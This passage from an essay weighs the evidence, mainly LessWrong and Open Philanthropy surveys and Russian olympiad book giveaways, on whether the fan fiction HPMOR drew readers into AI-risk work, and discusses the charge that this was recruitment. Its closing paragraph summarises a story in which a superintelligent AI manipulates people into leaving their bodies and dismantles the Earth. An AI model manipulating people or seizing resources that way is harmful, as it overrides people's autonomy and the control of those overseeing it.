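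The label also puts some people off. When Alez announced his archive, one LessWrong user replied that they didn't read rational fiction because they couldn't call themselves "even sufficiently rational", so the point would be lost on them. This is only one comment, but the user had read HPMOR and thought it was nice, so HPMOR had reached a reader whom the wider genre hadn't.

Members of r/rational have argued about the charge. A user called Batpresident started a thread asking whether the community was a bit snobby, and another user, cyberdsaiyan, denied that it was. Others accept that there is a problem, including Yudkowsky, according to Fanlore, which cites a thread about reducing negativity on the subreddit. Yudkowsky and another member also conceded that rational stories tend to neglect emotion, and agreed that writers should avoid this.

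Some of the sharpest complaints about the genre come from its fans. One r/rational member who likes stories about exploiting magical powers was fed up with supposedly clever heroes who behave like "mindless murder hoboes", taking reckless risks just to become the strongest. The poster could think of only one exception, a serial called *Super Supportive*, and asked for others.

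## Did HPMOR and the genre lead readers to AI-risk ideas?

AI barely appears in HPMOR. The closest reference is a magic mirror near the end, whose inscription, read backwards, says it shows "your coherent extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky had used that phrase since 2004 for what he thought a very powerful AI should aim at, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Readers who didn't already know the phrase would learn nothing about AI from the mirror.

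If HPMOR did lead readers to worry about AI, it did so mostly by sending them elsewhere. One route was through its website's links to the Sequences on LessWrong, where readers would also find Yudkowsky's argument that a powerful AI won't share human values unless somebody works out how to build them in. The other was through the author's notes, in which he told fans when to expect the next chapter and often asked them to do things while they waited.

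### What Yudkowsky asked of his readers

In HPMOR's notes for autumn 2013, Yudkowsky invited readers to a technical talk at MIT called "Recursion in Rational Agents" and to an HPMOR fan meetup there the next evening. He asked for volunteer test subjects for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. He also announced a talk in Oxford on effective altruism and "Friendly AI", his term at the time for AI that would reliably do good.

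In December Yudkowsky published three chapters and a longer appeal. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did research on making advanced AI safe, and the investor Peter Thiel had offered $250,000 to match donations to it. New major donors would have their gifts matched three to one. Yudkowsky calculated that a first-time gift of $2,500, matched by the donor's employer, would bring MIRI $20,000. CFAR had a $150,000 matching fund and needed a director of operations.

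He ended the note by borrowing a term from role-playing games, where a PC is a character controlled by a player. "To be a PC, you've got to involve yourself in the Plot," he told readers. He thought the plot of our time, seen from a hundred million years in the future, would probably be the creation of AI or the next great advance in human rationality. He couldn't understand why so few people tried to join in, and added that important things get done by "whoever actually shows up".

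Yudkowsky (2015) made another appeal in *Author's Note 119*, four days before the final chapter. MIRI wanted an executive who could run complicated projects without supervision, and "competent mathematicians" to work on giving advanced AI the right values. He also said it would be hard to explain briefly why a Harry Potter fan fiction was a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiad contestants for that work.

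So by 2015 Yudkowsky saw recruitment as one of the story's uses, though it is less clear whether he planned it that way in 2010. In the same note he admitted that his fiction had drawbacks for the projects people associated with him, because it attracted sneering on social media and from journalists. Any estimate of how many people HPMOR brought to AI risk should subtract the people it put off, but nobody seems to have counted them.

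### What the LessWrong surveys show

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's members since 2009. Scott Alexander ran the surveys for several years before others took over. The 2024 survey, the newest with results on LessWrong's *Surveys* page, asked how people found the site.

| Survey | Responses | Referred by HPMOR | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 262 | 22.1% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 400 | 24.4% |
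| 2023 | 558 | 149 | 28.5% |
| 2024 | 279 | 57 | 21.9% |

HPMOR was the largest single source of members in both of the later surveys. Some of those members arrived while Yudkowsky was still writing it, but others came later. Of the 42 respondents to the 2024 survey who had found the community within the past year, 8 named HPMOR, one fewer than named Alexander's blog. The sample is tiny, but the result is still impressive for a fan fiction that had ended almost ten years earlier.

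The surveys are good evidence that HPMOR brought people to LessWrong. They are weaker evidence about what happened to those people next.

One member, who had wondered whether HPMOR was a waste of time as a way to build the community, compared the 2012 arrivals with everyone else. The arrivals averaged 24.5 years old, about four years younger than the rest, and 52% were students, compared with 37% of the rest. The two groups reported similar IQ scores. Another member compared answers to four questions that CFAR had taken from research on common reasoning errors. People referred by HPMOR got 64% right, compared with 74% for those who had been in the community since Overcoming Bias and 66% for everyone else.

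One question asked respondents to choose between three migraine drugs. One drug was obviously worse than another, so including it should not have affected the choice. Only 41% of HPMOR's recruits passed, compared with 57% of the oldest members. On a question about small samples, HPMOR's recruits did slightly better than the other newcomers. The HPMOR group had about 250 people, so the two-point gap between them and the other newcomers could easily be chance. Nobody tested them before they read the story, so we can't tell from the scores whether it taught them anything.

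In the 2012 survey, Alexander also asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Unfriendly AI came third with 13.5%, behind an engineered pandemic (23%) and environmental collapse (14.5%). More than half of the respondents had read every chapter of HPMOR published by then. Most of these readers, though they used the site Yudkowsky founded, evidently thought another disaster was more likely.

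Respondents who chose pandemics may still have taken AI seriously, since a person who ranked it a close second would have been counted only under pandemics. One of them said they would have answered differently if the question had been about outright extinction. But few respondents had taken up the invitations in the author's notes. At least three-quarters of those who answered a question about donations to MIRI and CFAR had given nothing, and in 2013 only 6.4% of respondents had been to a full CFAR workshop.

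Treating everyone who read HPMOR as someone it recruited would also be a mistake. In the 2013 survey, 912 people (55.7%) had read all of HPMOR published by then, but only 400 said it had referred them to LessWrong. At least 512 of those readers must have found the site some other way, and many probably read the story because they already liked the site. The surveys also miss anyone who finished HPMOR, looked briefly at LessWrong and left.

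### People who went on to work on AI risk

People who had taken up the cause are a better group to examine. In 2020, Open Philanthropy (Open Phil), a large funder of work on AI risk, surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future, often by preventing human extinction. Respondents described in their own words how they had come to it. A researcher then used their answers to give each person up to three tags for how they first encountered effective altruism or neighbouring ideas, mostly rationality and extinction risk.

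The tagging required some judgement. If a friend casually mentioned HPMOR, and the respondent loved it and went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong, the researcher credited the story instead of the friend, reasoning that any friend could have made the recommendation, "while HPMOR has to be HPMOR". The researcher conceded that this might be inconsistent, and it does tilt the count a little in HPMOR's favour.

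Even so, personal contact was the most common route. Open Phil also found that a somewhat larger share of its respondents came through LessWrong and HPMOR than in that year's general survey of effective altruists. The two surveys used different categories, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that HPMOR mattered more for people drawn to AI and extinction risks than for those drawn to causes such as global poverty. The typical respondent first encountered these ideas at 20, in about 2015, the year HPMOR finished.

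The respondents had come to the attention of Open Phil's advisers, so they aren't a sample of HPMOR's readers. The survey can give some idea of how many people in the field came to it through the story, but not of how likely a reader was to enter the field. Even if every respondent had read HPMOR, only a tiny share of its readers might have done so.

Alexander makes a much bolder claim, that HPMOR "basically one-shotted a substantial percent of the world's smartest STEM undergrads". The claim appears in *Book Review* (2025), an Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode also published in writing. The episode reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Alexander recalls that he and others had gently suggested HPMOR was a poor use of Yudkowsky's time, and he now thinks they were spectacularly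 wrong. He says he still meets bright MIT students working on AI safety who publicly credit an adviser for their interest but admit in private that it was the fanfic.

Alexander has known this community since its early days, so his change of mind is some evidence. If students are embarrassed to name a Harry Potter story in public, some may also have left it out when writing to a funder, and Open Phil's figures could be too low. But he gives no number for his "substantial percent", and a famous rationalist blogger will meet unusually many students who like rationalist fiction. His estimate that HPMOR gained Yudkowsky "a few billion dollars in free labor" values the students at what AI companies pay their most sought-after researchers, and is at least partly a joke about those salaries.

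He also says that hundreds of thousands of people read the story. With a low estimate of 200,000 readers, the 400 people who named HPMOR in the 2013 survey would be 0.2% of them. Even if ten times as many had come to LessWrong through the story, that would be only 2%. Alexander and the sceptics could both be right, because HPMOR may have been important to a small field while nearly all its readers kept their existing views on AI.

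Yudkowsky still treats HPMOR's fans as people likely to care about AI. In July 2025, he gave a long interview about writing HPMOR that also promoted his book on AI risk, which came out two months later. One reader replied with a toast to HPMOR's unpublished epilogues coming out "before the end of humanity".

### Would they have arrived anyway?

A newcomer introducing themselves in *Open Thread Autumn 2025* (2025), a discussion on LessWrong, had found the site through HPMOR and was starting a student group for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. This is a clear path from the story to AI activism, but the newcomer had also recently lost their religion, and said that "taking death seriously" had made them rethink how they spent their time. HPMOR's hero is obsessed with defeating death, so the story may have contributed to that too, and it's hard to say what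 would have happened without it.

Thirteen of the 217 people in the Open Phil survey described discovering two clusters of these ideas separately, such as LessWrong and a charity evaluator, and learning only later that they were connected. The researcher suspected that the real number was much higher, because the survey had no question about it. Without HPMOR, people like these might have arrived a year or two later.

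HPMOR probably made the most difference early on. In 2011 there were few popular introductions to the idea that AI could be catastrophic, and most were by Yudkowsky or people he knew. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a much wider audience, came out in 2014. Readers today can easily hear about it without fan fiction. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that people viewed his post more than a hundred million times within a day.

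### Giving the book to olympiad winners

Some of HPMOR's admirers tried to get it to talented readers directly. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, awarded $28,000 for giving printed copies to winners of mathematics olympiads. Yudkowsky had described something very similar in 2015.

Effective altruists argued on their forum about giving the book to winners of a mathematics olympiad. One objected that if the aim was to teach reasoning, these students needed help least. A defender replied that thinking clearly about important questions is a different skill, and that politicians and the heads of AI companies don't consult Bostrom for his olympiad mathematics. Another argued that mathematics contestants were a better choice than, for example, engineering contestants because summer camps for gifted teenagers already existed with links to the community, so a student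 who liked the book would have somewhere to go next. That seems a stronger argument than the first defence, and it also shows that the book was meant as a first step into the community.

Alexander later turned down a proposal to give copies of HPMOR to students in Bangalore. He did so because the last people to try a giveaway had angered many others by spending charity money on a fan fiction, and he hated people being angry at him. He still thought a surprising number of people had joined the movement through HPMOR, and he said someone had calculated that giveaways were extremely cost-effective. He suggested that somebody else pay for the copies and said he might reimburse them if it worked.

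The largest giveaway was in Russia and was unrelated to the 2019 grant. Mikhail Samin had raised money from fans to print a Russian translation in three hardback volumes. In December 2022 his team began mailing spare sets to winners of national and international olympiads, first in mathematics and computing, then in physics, chemistry and biology. Some winners also received *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI, or *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. In an earlier discussion, *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, the organisers said that AI alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, was the only cause for which they expected to have materials in Russian.

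Samin (2025) reports in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that about 1,500 students and former students had received copies, including more than 60 medallists at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. Libraries had requested and received another 2,126. The project had distributed around 15,000 copies in total, mostly to the people who had paid for the printing, and Samin put the average delivery cost at about $5. When the donations ran out, the team spent about 2.2 million roubles of its own money on books and postage.

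Still, the known results are small. The only follow-up had been an email to some of the winners still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and a couple of them became fellows. Samin evidently didn't expect the book alone to interest the medallists in AI risk. He was looking for a Russian speaker to go through them one by one, send the promising ones a short summary of the danger from AI, and offer to call them. He thought this could be a better use of a researcher's time than most technical work on alignment.

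A harsher critic in the discussion assumed that most recipients either hadn't read HPMOR or had read it for fun and ignored its message, "which was not very heavily sold". Samin had the winners' email addresses and could have settled this with a short questionnaire asking whether they had read the book and what they now thought about AI. Comparing their answers with those of winners from the years just before the giveaway would have come closer to measuring the story's own effect than anything else described here.

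### Is this recruitment?

Another commenter told Samin that the plan "screams 'cult tactic' to me", and asked whether effective altruism was supposed to help the wider world or to pick out valuable people and get them to help effective altruists. Samin answered that AI was probably the most important problem humanity had ever faced. He wanted capable people to learn about it and be able to work on it if they judged it worth their time.

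The reply is decent, and charities and universities often court gifted students. Still, his own wording partly supports the critic. He wrote that it could be valuable to "alignment-pill these people", and that giving books directly to students was better than going through schools because "then we get to have their contact details". A teenager who wins a prize and receives a free fantasy novel may not realise that the sender hopes to change their career.

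Duncan makes the criticism at much greater length. He calls HPMOR a "recruiting pipeline" into a subculture with its own sacred texts and holidays. He says its alumni now staff AI companies, safety institutes and the foundations that fund them. He describes a winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, with a choir and nearly five hundred people, where the lights went down one by one and the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the audience that he didn't think humanity was going to make it. Duncan argues that the public should know how these people came to believe their warnings before trusting them.

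HPMOR's notes support part of this. Arnold had a cameo in chapter 78, and in October 2013 the notes linked to the fundraiser for his first public version of the same ceremony. Yudkowsky was offering readers a community with rituals as well as arguments. Members of LessWrong have noticed the resemblance too. When Alexander asked them in 2012 to describe the site in a sentence, one wrote "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter."

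The charge that the movement was "closed" is harder to support. Yudkowsky published the story online for free and asked for money and staff in public notes, and Duncan himself says that the people he describes are not a secret society. In the 2012 survey, about 70% of respondents had never been to a meetup. Their answers about catastrophe show that most didn't share their founder's greatest fear, so if the movement demanded agreement, it didn't get it on that question. How people came to believe that AI is dangerous doesn't determine whether it is, but it is a fair reason to check their arguments with extra care.

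### What about the rest of the genre?

Almost all of this evidence concerns HPMOR alone. None of the four surveys listed *Luminosity*, *Worm* or r/rational among the ways people had found LessWrong. In the 2023 survey, 5.4% of respondents considered themselves part of the community around glowfic, a form of collaborative online fiction that Yudkowsky has also written. But they were already on LessWrong, and the question wasn't about how they had found it.

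Some stories in the genre deal with AI far more directly than HPMOR does. In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a *My Little Pony* fan fiction by a writer called Iceman, a games company builds a superintelligent AI and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". To do this, the AI persuades people one after another to abandon their bodies for a simulated pony world, and it eventually takes apart the Earth for materials. A reader who had never visited LessWrong could learn from the story how an AI might do what its makers asked and still be a disaster. If any rational fiction changed minds about AI by itself, this story is more likely to have done so than HPMOR, but nobody has surveyed its readers about this.
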